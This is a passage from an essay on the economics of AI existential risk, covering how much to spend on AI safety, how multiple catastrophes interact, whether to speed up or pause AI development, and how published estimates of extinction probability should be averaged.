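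Chevalier tests Jones's figures against what governments already spend to prevent asteroid collisions, another possible cause of extinction. She puts the yearly chance of a collision deadly to all or a large part of the United States at about 2.4 in a million, and guesses that American efforts since 2015 have halved it. Over ten years, that lowers the risk by 1.2 in 100,000 and saves about 4,000 American lives on average. At a generous estimate, the work cost $3 billion, or roughly $750,000 per life saved. Jones's benchmark for a danger ten years away is $7.5 million per life, ten times as much.

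People may pay a low price for safety because it is cheap, not because they place a low value on survival. Chevalier therefore assumes that further spending would have bought safety at the same price, so that the decision not to buy more is evidence of how much people value it. Her other evidence suggests that the public would have supported more spending. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of Americans thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suspects that voters find such small probabilities hard to judge, and that countries leave one another to pay. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

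Both problems could be worse for AI, because the probability of catastrophe is more disputed and a country that ignores the danger may also get richer by doing so. But even at $750,000 a life, removing a 1% risk of death over 20 years would be worth $375 per American a year, or about $130 billion a year for the country.

### What the world spends now, and what more money could buy

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives the most recent estimates of charitable spending, as of 1 November 2026. Its entries add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, which expects to spend $1 billion, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. That total is probably somewhat too high, because the $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general and some funders give through others on the list.

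The larger uncertainty is how much AI companies and governments spend on their own safety work, which the list leaves out. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. No reliable total seems to exist for company spending. If companies and governments together spent five times as much as the charities, the world total would be about $11 billion.

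By comparison, 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion. Jones has also suggested a third of 1%, or about $100 billion, as a more modest target that is easy to justify. That is more than 50 times current charitable spending and about nine times the guess of $11 billion. Jones told Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

Research probably could not absorb $100 billion a year soon. Only a few thousand people work on AI risk, so that would be tens of millions of dollars each. Funders are already short of organisations to support. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving called for founders to start new ones, with potentially $200 million or more available to those that grow. Deciding who should get the money is also difficult. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million of grants in its main 2026 round, more than twice what it had planned, and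 the head of the company that runs the process said it had caused confusion and delays.

These constraints limit how fast spending can grow, and higher pay and new institutes would loosen them over time. They suggest that returns diminish more steeply within any one year than in Jones's model, where a dollar spent in the first year does as much as a dollar spent in the tenth. That favours starting early and increasing spending gradually.

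"Spending" could also include costs other than research. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, observes that most proposals for making AI safer would also change how companies develop it. If a safety rule delays a profitable system by six months, the lost income is part of the rule's cost, just as lost output was part of the cost of Covid-19 precautions. Such costs could easily reach $100 billion without any new laboratories. Jones's model treats safety spending as separate from the decision about how fast to develop AI, but counting these costs links the two. Lashkari also compares AI risk with climate change. The United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on preventing climate change, so a society can sustain spending on that scale for a danger that lies mostly in the future.

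Today's charitable spending of $1.85 billion a year is easy to defend. Counting only American lives, it pays for itself if each year's spending lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 in 1.8 million. There is also a strong case for spending several times as much if good projects are available. The case for spending hundreds of times as much depends on a high estimate of the risk, or on evidence about effectiveness that nobody has yet.

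### When there is more than one catastrophe

AI is only one of several dangers that might deserve a large budget. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a government can assess each project separately and approve every one whose benefits exceed its costs. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this method can fail when the projects are large, because paying for one leaves people poorer and changes how much the next is worth to them.

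Their simplest example has two periods, now and later. Consumption is 1 in both unless a catastrophe strikes. Two catastrophes are certain to strike before the later period unless prevented, and each halves consumption, so together they reduce it to 0.25. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption in both periods. With γ = 2 and no discounting, welfare in each period is −1/c, omitting the constant ū, which makes no difference here.

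| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

People facing two catastrophes would give up as much as 40% of consumption to prevent either one. Each project costs 35%, so each passes a cost-benefit test on its own. Yet preventing both is worse than preventing one, because after paying for the first project, people would give up only 33% of what they have left to prevent the second catastrophe, which is less than it costs. If each project cost 30%, both would be worthwhile.

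The example also shows how one danger affects the value of preventing another. People would pay 33% to prevent the first catastrophe if the second did not exist, but they pay 40% when it does, because the second would leave them poorer and so make each remaining unit of consumption more valuable. Martin and Pindyck call this the effect of background risk, and in their model it raises willingness to pay whenever γ is above 1.

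They reduce the general problem to a rule that they describe as "benefits add, costs multiply". Let w be the share of consumption that people would give up for good to prevent a catastrophe, and τ (tau) the share that preventing it would actually cost. Each is then converted into utility:

B = (1−w)^(1−γ) − 1

K = (1−τ)^(1−γ) − 1

The best set of projects is the one with the largest value of

(1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1+K)s)

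When the benefits and costs are tiny, this is almost the same as approving every project whose benefit exceeds its cost. When they are large, or when there are many small projects, each approved project raises the ratio of benefit to cost that the others need. With one project under way, a second is worthwhile only if its ratio, B₂/K₂, is greater than 1 + B₁, where B₁ is the first project's benefit.

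Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven dangers, using figures that they call rough and partly speculative. AI is not among them.

| Catastrophe | Cost of preventing it | Willingness to pay at γ = 2 | Prevent it? | Willingness to pay at γ = 4 | Prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
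| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

All seven projects pass the usual test at both values of γ, but society should carry out only five of them at γ = 2 and four at γ = 4. At γ = 2, the amounts people would pay to remove each danger separately add up to 46% of consumption, but they would pay only 34% to remove all seven together.

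The climate project enters the list at γ = 4 because a climate catastrophe is rare but severe. Martin and Pindyck assume a 0.4% chance each year and an average loss of a fifth of consumption. They assume bioterrorism is ten times as likely but does much less damage. A more risk-averse society cares more about the worst outcomes, so it pays for the climate project and drops the bioterrorism project. Extinction from AI would also be rare and extremely severe, so its place in such a ranking would presumably be just as sensitive to γ.

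### Adding lost lives

In that paper, every catastrophe leaves survivors who consume less, and the authors handle deaths by converting them roughly into lost consumption. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), Martin and Pindyck work out the conversion properly. They take the value of a statistical life to be seven times what a person consumes in a lifetime, near the middle of estimates that run from three to ten. If an event kills a fraction ψ (psi) of the population at random, it does as much harm as cutting everyone's consumption by

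1 − [1 + 7ψ(γ−1)]^(−1/(γ−1))

The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 killed about 5% of people in Europe and the United States but barely affected survivors' consumption. At γ = 2, a similar event today would be as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption, and at γ = 4 as bad as a 21% fall. Counting only lost output would miss nearly all of this harm.

With cautious assumptions about how often pandemics occur, Martin and Pindyck find that people should be willing to give up more than 10% of consumption every year to prevent them. A good part of that comes from the background risk of wars and depressions, which make people poorer. The threat of pandemics likewise raises what people would pay to prevent depressions. As before, people would pay less to remove both threats than the sum of what they would pay to remove each one alone.

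The conversion is unreliable for extinction because it uses a value of life estimated from small risks and assumes that survivors inherit the wealth of the dead. With ψ = 1 and γ = 2, the formula would make the death of everyone equivalent to an 88% fall in consumption, which few people would accept. The method is much more convincing for pandemics and for AI disasters that most people survive.

### Whether a larger risk elsewhere makes AI ignorable

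Even if nuclear war is the greater danger, the model gives little support for dealing with it and ignoring AI. Suppose γ = 2, and people would give up 20% of consumption to remove the risk of nuclear war and 5% to remove the risk from AI. If they pay to remove the nuclear risk, the most they should then pay to remove the AI risk falls from 5% to 4% of what they have left. If they leave the nuclear risk in place, the limit stays at 5%. An AI programme that costs 0.5% is well worth having in both cases.

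The interaction is strong only when the projects take a large share of income. Current spending on AI safety is at most a few hundredths of 1% of US GDP, and even the $100 billion target is only a third of 1%. At that scale, paying for one programme hardly changes what people can afford to spend on the other.

Society should sometimes spend money on a smaller danger that is cheap to reduce before a larger one that is expensive to reduce. Martin and Pindyck construct a case with three catastrophes in which the best plan is to prevent the two smaller ones and not the largest, even though the largest would be the right choice if society could prevent only one.

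They find that a background risk makes AI safety more valuable if it would leave survivors poorer. But a background risk of extinction makes AI safety less valuable, because people saved from AI might die anyway. The reduction is modest unless the other risk is very large. If nuclear war had a 10% chance of ending humanity before AI could, removing a 1% risk from AI would be worth a tenth less.

Some precautions also work against several dangers. Martin and Pindyck treat nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism as a single catastrophe if the same policy would prevent both, and add the benefits together. Better protection against engineered viruses would help whether a terrorist, a government or an AI designed them.

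The comparison with nuclear war would matter more if both causes had to share a fixed budget or the same few experts. A government in that position should ask how much risk the next million dollars would remove in each field. AI safety could be the better use of the money even if nuclear war were several times more likely.

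## Whether to speed up, slow down or wait

Safety research takes time as well as money. A society can give researchers more time by adopting a dangerous technology later or more gradually, but economists disagree about whether delay makes people safer. They differ mainly over how people discover a technology's dangers and whether the danger comes from living with existing technologies or from developing new ones.

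### The value of keeping an option open

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that a project can pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and still be worth postponing. This can happen when people cannot undo the project and will learn more about its effects by waiting.

Suppose AI brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 25% chance that it also does damage of 30 per period, for a net loss of 20. Before the second period begins, researchers will find out whether it is harmful. There is no discounting.

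The average gain per period is 10 − 25% × 30 = 2.5, so adopting AI now and keeping it for both periods is worth 5. People who wait gain nothing in the first period and adopt AI in the second only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 75% × 10 = 7.5. Waiting is better, even though adopting now also has a positive value.

The difference comes from being able to act on the information. People who waited but learned nothing would adopt AI in the second period anyway, for an average gain of 2.5. The information raises this to 7.5, so the option value of waiting is 5, twice the 2.5 that people give up in the first period.

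If people could abandon a harmful AI after the first period, adopting at once would be worth 2.5 + 7.5 = 10, and waiting would be a mistake. Waiting would also be a mistake if no information were coming, because adopting at once would be worth 5 and waiting only 2.5.

### Dangers that come to light with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extend this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but might cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability at that point, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

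A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain in a year is greater than the expected loss, which is

(probability that the danger exists) × (yearly chance that it strikes if it exists) × (chance that the sector is stuck) × (everything the sector then loses)

In their numerical example, the danger has a 20% chance of existing and, if it exists, a 5% chance of striking each year. Half of the sectors using the technology then cannot give it up, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. The table applies their formula to these values.

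| Years from now | Probability that the danger exists | Best adoption if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Best adoption if it grows 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the danger exists. The sectors with the least to lose adopt the technology first. Adoption then speeds up, because a fall in the probability from 4% to 2% halves the expected loss, which makes adoption worthwhile for sectors with up to roughly twice as much to lose.

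Adoption of the more productive technology should be slower for most of this period. It should start slightly ahead, because the technology overtakes the old one sooner, but fall behind after about 22 years. Damage grows with a technology's capabilities, so being stuck with a faster-growing technology is worse. At a 4% discount rate, the present value of permanent damage is 71 times its first-year amount if the damage grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8%. The value lost by waiting a few years is small compared with the value of the future.

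This paradox depends on the unusual assumption that an extra dollar is worth as much to a rich society as to a poor one, which Acemoglu and Lensman make by setting risk aversion, γ, to zero. If γ were 1.5 and consumption as a whole grew at these rates, the multiples of 71 and 500 would fall to about 19 and 17, and the paradox would probably disappear. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, so it can't describe the growth of 10% or more in Jones's examples without a very high discount rate. The case for gradual adoption is more robust than the paradox because it requires only that damage be irreversible and that information arrive over time.

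Private firms adopt AI too fast in this model because other people bear part of the damage. In one example, the damage would be four times a sector's output, but firms act as if it would be only twice output. Adoption is then complete after about 31 years instead of 43 at the lower growth rate, and after 40 instead of 59 at the higher one. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would then be among the first to use it. A uniform tax on AI would slow adoption without correcting the order. A higher tax on the most dangerous sectors would correct it, and a temporary ban on AI in those sectors would at least help.

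### Dangers that only use reveals

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a danger comes to light at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that if AI is harmful, the chance of noticing in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. Delaying all adoption achieves nothing in this model, because nobody learns whether AI is harmful until some of the economy uses it.

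The earlier example shows how much this matters. The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period, with the expected gain in brackets.

| | Time reveals the harm | Only use reveals the harm |
|---|---|---|
| People can abandon AI | Full (10) | Full (10) |
| People cannot abandon AI | None (7.5) | 75% (5.3) |

In the bottom right case, people who waited would learn nothing by the second period. If they instead adopted AI in three-quarters of the economy, they would have a good chance of noticing the harm before adopting it in the rest, although they couldn't undo what they had already done.

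Learning through use can justify adopting a technology with an expected loss. If the probability of harm is 35%, AI loses 0.5 per period on average, so without learning nobody should adopt it. If only use reveals the harm and people can abandon AI, they should adopt it fully to find out, which is worth 6. If they cannot abandon it, they should start with 46% of the economy, which is worth about 1. In that case, experimenting is worthwhile up to a 38% probability of harm. Gans's formula gives a limit of 43%, apparently because it leaves out the option of never adopting AI.

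The two models therefore make different factual assumptions about whether people can discover AI's harms without using it widely. Testing new drugs and building materials beforehand works fairly well, but Gans thinks testing works less well when the harm depends on how people react. For example, generative AI might demotivate students at first but later give them better, personalised teaching, and a laboratory test would probably detect only the first effect.

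Gans mainly considers harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can survive and respond to. Learning through use works much less well for extinction risks, because the first unmistakable signal might be the catastrophe itself. Weaker systems could still provide useful warnings if stronger ones fail in similar ways. Acemoglu and Lensman's optimism about years without a disaster depends on a similar condition. If a danger appears only above some level of capability, such years below that level are little evidence that it doesn't exist.

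People probably learn in both ways. Koh and Sanguanmoo (*Technology Speed Limits*, 2026) combine them in a model of a firm that may know more than its regulator and cares too little about harm to others. They recommend a cap on how far the firm can scale up its technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. A firm that goes slower than the cap does no harm, since it is probably keeping its options open in case of bad news. The cap matters when the firm would go faster than society wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows. But the regulator has to work out the right speed from its own evidence, and the model leaves out rival firms and countries that the regulator doesn't control.

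### The case for speeding up

All these models compare a new technology with a safe alternative, but the present is already dangerous because nuclear weapons and engineered diseases exist. Aschenbrenner (2019) drafted a model of growth and extinction that includes such dangers, and developed it with the economist Philip Trammell in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). Their work is the strongest formal support for putting growth first.

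Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology with a hazard rate of 1% a year before reaching a safe one. If the stage lasts 50 years, the chance of catastrophe is 39%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance falls to 22%. If technology stops advancing, the danger never ends, and the chance of catastrophe reaches 63% after a century and 95% after three.

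In this example, going faster makes survival more likely even if technology becomes more dangerous before it becomes safer, because people spend less time at every dangerous level. If technology never becomes safe enough, a catastrophe happens eventually at any speed, though going faster could make it happen sooner.

This argument gives no reason to expect a safe stage, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add one. Let A be the level of technology and x the share of potential consumption that people actually consume. They give up the rest to reduce the hazard, for instance by monitoring for pandemics or banning risky production methods. The hazard is

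δ = k × A^α × x^β

where k is a constant, α measures how much more dangerous better technology is, and β measures how well giving up consumption reduces the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, which means that a society can always become safer by spending all its new wealth on protection.

At first the best policy is to consume everything and let the hazard rise. As people get richer, survival becomes worth more relative to consumption, so they spend a growing share on safety. If γ is above 1, but not otherwise, the hazard eventually falls fast enough for humanity to have a real chance of surviving indefinitely. The British estimates of γ in the first section are all above 1.

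The hazard therefore rises and then falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, after a similar theory about inequality. As a society grows richer, it gains less from extra consumption, so it spends more on protecting itself. The same diminishing returns led Jones's planner to stop AI early. Faster growth shortens the dangerous period. It can also reduce the hazard before anyone is richer, because people have more reason to protect a future they expect to be better.

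The result holds at any positive discount rate, so the planner doesn't need to care much about distant generations. Under these assumptions, even someone who cared only about humanity's survival should want technology to advance faster. Those who want to slow it down need to show that the danger works differently or that governments will respond badly.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard today is 0.1% a year and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. An immediate ten-year leap in technology raises this chance by about 0.7 percentage points, so the leap would do more harm than good if it carried its own extinction risk of more than about 1.1%. If today's hazard were 1% a year, that threshold would be about 10%.

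The simulation also requires large sacrifices. People begin to spend on safety about 25 years from now, and a century after that they consume at most 30% of what they could. Growth makes this spending affordable, but risk would not fall as it does in the simulation if society got richer without spending on safety.

### Risk per year and risk per step

The argument so far assumes that the danger depends on how long people spend at each level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk. They contrast it with transition risk, which comes from moving to a new level, for example by switching on an AI system more capable than any before it.

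To cover both, they make the yearly hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). If ζ is 0, speed has no effect on the yearly hazard, as with state risk. If ζ is 1, each step carries a fixed risk, so doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard, perhaps because researchers have less time to check each step. The table shows the total risk of a passage that, at normal speed, takes 50 years and carries a hazard of 1% a year.

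| ζ | Normal speed | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 22% |
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 39% | 63% |

Without a policy response, acceleration raises total risk whenever ζ is above 1. Stopping for good, unlike slowing down, avoids all the later steps and their risks. Jones's models of AI correspond to ζ = 1, so in them total risk depends on how far society goes but not on how fast.

A policy response can make acceleration safer, because faster and more dangerous progress leads people to spend more on protection. Once they are making sacrifices for safety, acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ−1). With the simulation's values, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, that limit is 5. Before the sacrifices begin, the limit is still 1. The higher limit also depends on the assumption that protecting many experiments at once costs no more than protecting one. That assumption is reasonable for monitoring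 wastewater, but not for equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, this rate can be finite if faster experimentation makes each step more dangerous. The safest rate could therefore be higher or lower than today's.

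For example, suppose the total risk at today's speed is 39% and ζ is 2 for the transition risk. If four-fifths of the total hazard is state risk, doubling the speed lowers the total risk to 33% and halving it raises the risk to 57%. If four-fifths is transition risk, doubling the speed raises the total risk to 57% and halving it lowers the risk to 33%. In both cases stopping partway is fatal in the long run because some state risk remains, but that alone is no reason to prefer one speed over the other.

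The theory also concerns speeding up all technology in balance, and advancing AI faster than everything else may upset that balance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at a fixed pace however fast the dangerous technology advances. If the danger grows slowly enough, humanity may survive forever, but if it grows faster, a catastrophe becomes certain. Laws, international agreements and safety research might also improve at a fixed pace if AI doesn't speed them up.

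### Whether wealth would buy safety

Most critics of the theory doubt that societies would respond as the planner does. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's earlier model the best argument that today's danger is temporary, but objects that it ties risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The 2024 version answers much of this objection by making risk depend directly on technology. It still assumes that giving up enough consumption can always reduce the risk.

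A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the 2019 forum post that introduced the first draft, argued that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that getting richer does not remove this fear. Growiec and Prettner add that a lack of coordination could prevent spending on safety, and that an AI in control of the economy might underestimate the danger if its values were fixed before anyone recognised that danger.

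Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result. They also stress that the result is no argument against regulating dangerous technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways growth makes people safer. Popular accounts have been less careful. In *AI acceleration*, Pethokoukis used the 2024 version of their paper to argue that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all, but did not mention transition risk.

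### Waiting early and moving fast later

State risk makes delay dangerous, but much less so while existing systems are weak. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) combines both kinds of risk with safety research that protects against every later system. Houlden's pauses work similarly, but Gan also shows when a pause is most useful.

The numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months, and that half of it is state risk.

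A pause is worthwhile only if the research done during it removes more risk than the waiting adds. At the start, operating the existing system carries a risk of about 0.2% a month, so a 12-month pause adds little danger, and the safety research done during it cuts the total risk from 75% to 40%. Near the end of the 18 months, a one-month pause would carry a risk of more than 40%, even if all the freed computing power went to safety research.

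The fall to 40% is the AI Futures Project's estimate of what strict safety rules could achieve. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match that estimate, so the fall is not independent evidence that a pause would work.

Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling of about 1.6% per company and to delay no advance by more than a year, so that a rival country could not catch up. One plan is to spend the first year entirely on safety research, then develop AI along the original path a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so repeating the path takes an eighth of a company's computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. If safety research is 69% as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator can keep both promises, and the total risk falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five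 years.

Without any safety research, the hazard from operating the final system would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months for research and development together. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no schedule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

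## Deciding without an agreed probability

Jones's basic budget for AI safety assumes a 1% chance of extinction, while Gan's schedule starts from a 75% chance of losing control. Both models require a probability that nobody has measured. Other published estimates run from well under 1% to about a third.

### Who has estimated the risk

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey, which 2,778 AI researchers answered in autumn 2023. It seems to be the survey that Jones cites. Each respondent received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for the probability that AI advances would cause this, 10% for the probability that people's inability to control AI would cause it, and 5% for the probability that AI advances would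 cause it within 100 years.

Loss of control is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be likelier than extinction from AI in general. Different people answered the two questions, and the medians exaggerate the gap between their answers because many people choose round numbers. The share who gave a probability of at least 10% was 47% for AI in general and 51% for loss of control. Still, a respondent's answer of 5% is clearly a rough impression.

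Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the group that runs the survey, reports that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%. That makes such a bias less likely, but it also means that many of these estimates come from people who had hardly considered the question.

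The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, some of them experts and others "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The organisers paid participants to persuade one another, but Karger and colleagues (2023) found in *Forecasting existential risks* that months of debate hardly changed either group's estimates, and that the groups disagreed most about AI.

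Their record since then does not settle who was right. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. The superforecasters did worse on AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they had given a 9% chance to the score that AI reached on a well-known mathematics test, while experts had given it 21%. This is some reason to distrust the superforecasters' low estimate of the chance of extinction, though someone can underestimate what AI can do without underestimating how dangerous it is.

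The wording of a question can matter far more than who answers it. AI Impacts describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those from the usual question. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who believed the risk was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. The reply is reasonable, but the experiment remains the best evidence that people's stated percentages may not mean much.

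Newer forecasts mostly concern a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, which is easier to define than disempowerment. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts about this in May and June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave AI a 1% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2050 if AI progresses slowly, and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Part of the disagreement about danger is therefore about how capable AI will become.

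The Forecasting Research Institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) also takes the median forecast of four leading AI models, each of which does its own web research. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the median was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050, with the models' 2050 forecasts ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute says that on its own benchmark, one AI model matched superforecasters in July. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such comparisons, gives more reason for doubt, finding that professional forecasters are still ahead of individual AI systems on another leaderboard. Neither comparison tests forecasts of unprecedented events decades away.

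| Forecasters | Date | Outcome caused by AI | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 2026 | Over 10% of humanity dead by 2050 | 2% |
| AI experts | 2026 | Over 10% of humanity dead by 2100 | 5% |
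| AI models | 2026 | At least 10% of humanity dead by 2050 | 6% |
| AI models | 2026 | At least 10% of humanity dead by 2100 | 12.3% |

The word "catastrophe" can also mean something much milder. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a late-2025 study of 272 experts, participants gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Their examples of such an outcome were over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. A severe enough series of cyberattacks could cause losses that large without killing anyone.

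### Why the average matters

Suppose that one theory of AI implies a 0.01% chance of extinction and another implies 10%, and that both are equally credible. Let S be welfare if humanity survives and D welfare if it does not. Expected welfare is

½ × [(1 − 0.0001) × S + 0.0001 × D] + ½ × [(1 − 0.1) × S + 0.1 × D]

which simplifies to

(1 − p) × S + p × D, where p = ½ × 0.01% + ½ × 10% = 5.005%

A planner who maximises expected welfare should therefore act just like someone who is sure the risk is about 5%. Replacing 0.01% with one in a billion lowers the average only from 5.005% to 5%.

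The median of a group's probability estimates is the wrong summary for a cost-benefit analysis. When Grace and colleagues asked all their respondents how likely "extremely bad" long-run outcomes were, such as extinction, the median answer was 5% but the mean was 9%. Someone who found every respondent equally credible should use 9%.

Few people would find all the theories equally credible, and the existence of two estimates is no reason to give each half the weight. The choice of weights greatly affects the average. If the 10% theory has only a 1% chance of being right, the average falls to 0.11%.

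Another objection is that a plain average gives too much weight to the highest estimate. One alternative is to convert the probabilities into odds and take their geometric mean, which turns 0.01% and 10% into 0.33%, a fifteenth of the plain average. But this method gives the same influence to the lowest estimate. If the lower estimate were one in a trillion instead of 0.01%, the result would be about one in three million, even with the other still at 10%. The plain average is right when one of two theories is true and nobody knows which. The geometric mean is easier to justify when the estimates are noisy, draw on the same evidence and tend to be wrong by some multiple.

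Averaging yearly hazard rates also overstates the chance of catastrophe over a longer period, because each safe year makes the lower hazard more likely. The average should instead be taken over the chances for the whole period. If the hazard is either 0.01% or 1% a year, with equal probability, the chance of catastrophe over a century is either 1% or 63%, which averages 32%. Using the average hazard of about 0.5% a year would give 40%. When people can learn and change course, as in the models of waiting in the previous section, the spread of the estimates matters as well as their average.

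*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from AI as Normal Technology, makes the more sweeping objection that forecasts of extinction from AI are far too unreliable for governments to use. Averaging bad estimates doesn't make them good, and the "1 in X" experiment supports this view. But a government that ignores the forecasts still has to decide how much to spend, and spending nothing makes sense only if the risk is very small or nothing can reduce it. AI Impacts makes a similar point, that policy always depends on somebody's guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of one official.

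Officials can rely less on any one probability estimate by calculating how much of the risk a budget must remove to pay for itself. A $100 billion safety budget would have to remove 29% of a 0.01% risk, but only 0.06% of a 5% risk. Officials can then ask whether they believe the budget would at least break even, which is easier to answer than whether the risk is 3% or 6%.

### The case for setting the number aside

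Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for situations in which no one can assign well-founded probabilities to the outcomes. Roulette involves only risk, because anyone can work out the odds. The long-run effects of a new kind of technology may involve Knightian uncertainty.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made the best-known argument of this kind about AI. In an essay for the blog Marginal Revolution that The Free Press reprinted, Cowen (2023) observes that nobody at the start of the printing press or the age of fossil fuels had much idea what would follow. He argues that nobody can foresee the results of AI either, so the right attitude is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He adds that people become gloomier the longer they think about the subject, for the bad reason that it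 is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a complicated society would adapt.

Cowen concludes that the United States should "take the plunge", though he does not oppose work on safety and has funded some of it. He anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane with a radically uncertain chance of landing, and replies that staying on the ground is impossible. He argues that the calm of recent decades is ending anyway, that AI could help with other existential risks, and that China may take the lead if Americans hold back.

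Cowen expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which is itself a long-range forecast. If nobody can foresee such things, his optimism is as unfounded as the pessimism he criticises. The comparison with the printing press is also selective, since only people whose ancestors survived every earlier technology are around to make it.

His distrust of long arguments is more persuasive. He mocks "a nine-part argument" for doom, and a chain of plausible steps can be improbable as a whole, though not necessarily negligible. If each of nine steps has a 60% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the whole chain has a 1% chance, the same risk that Jones assumes.

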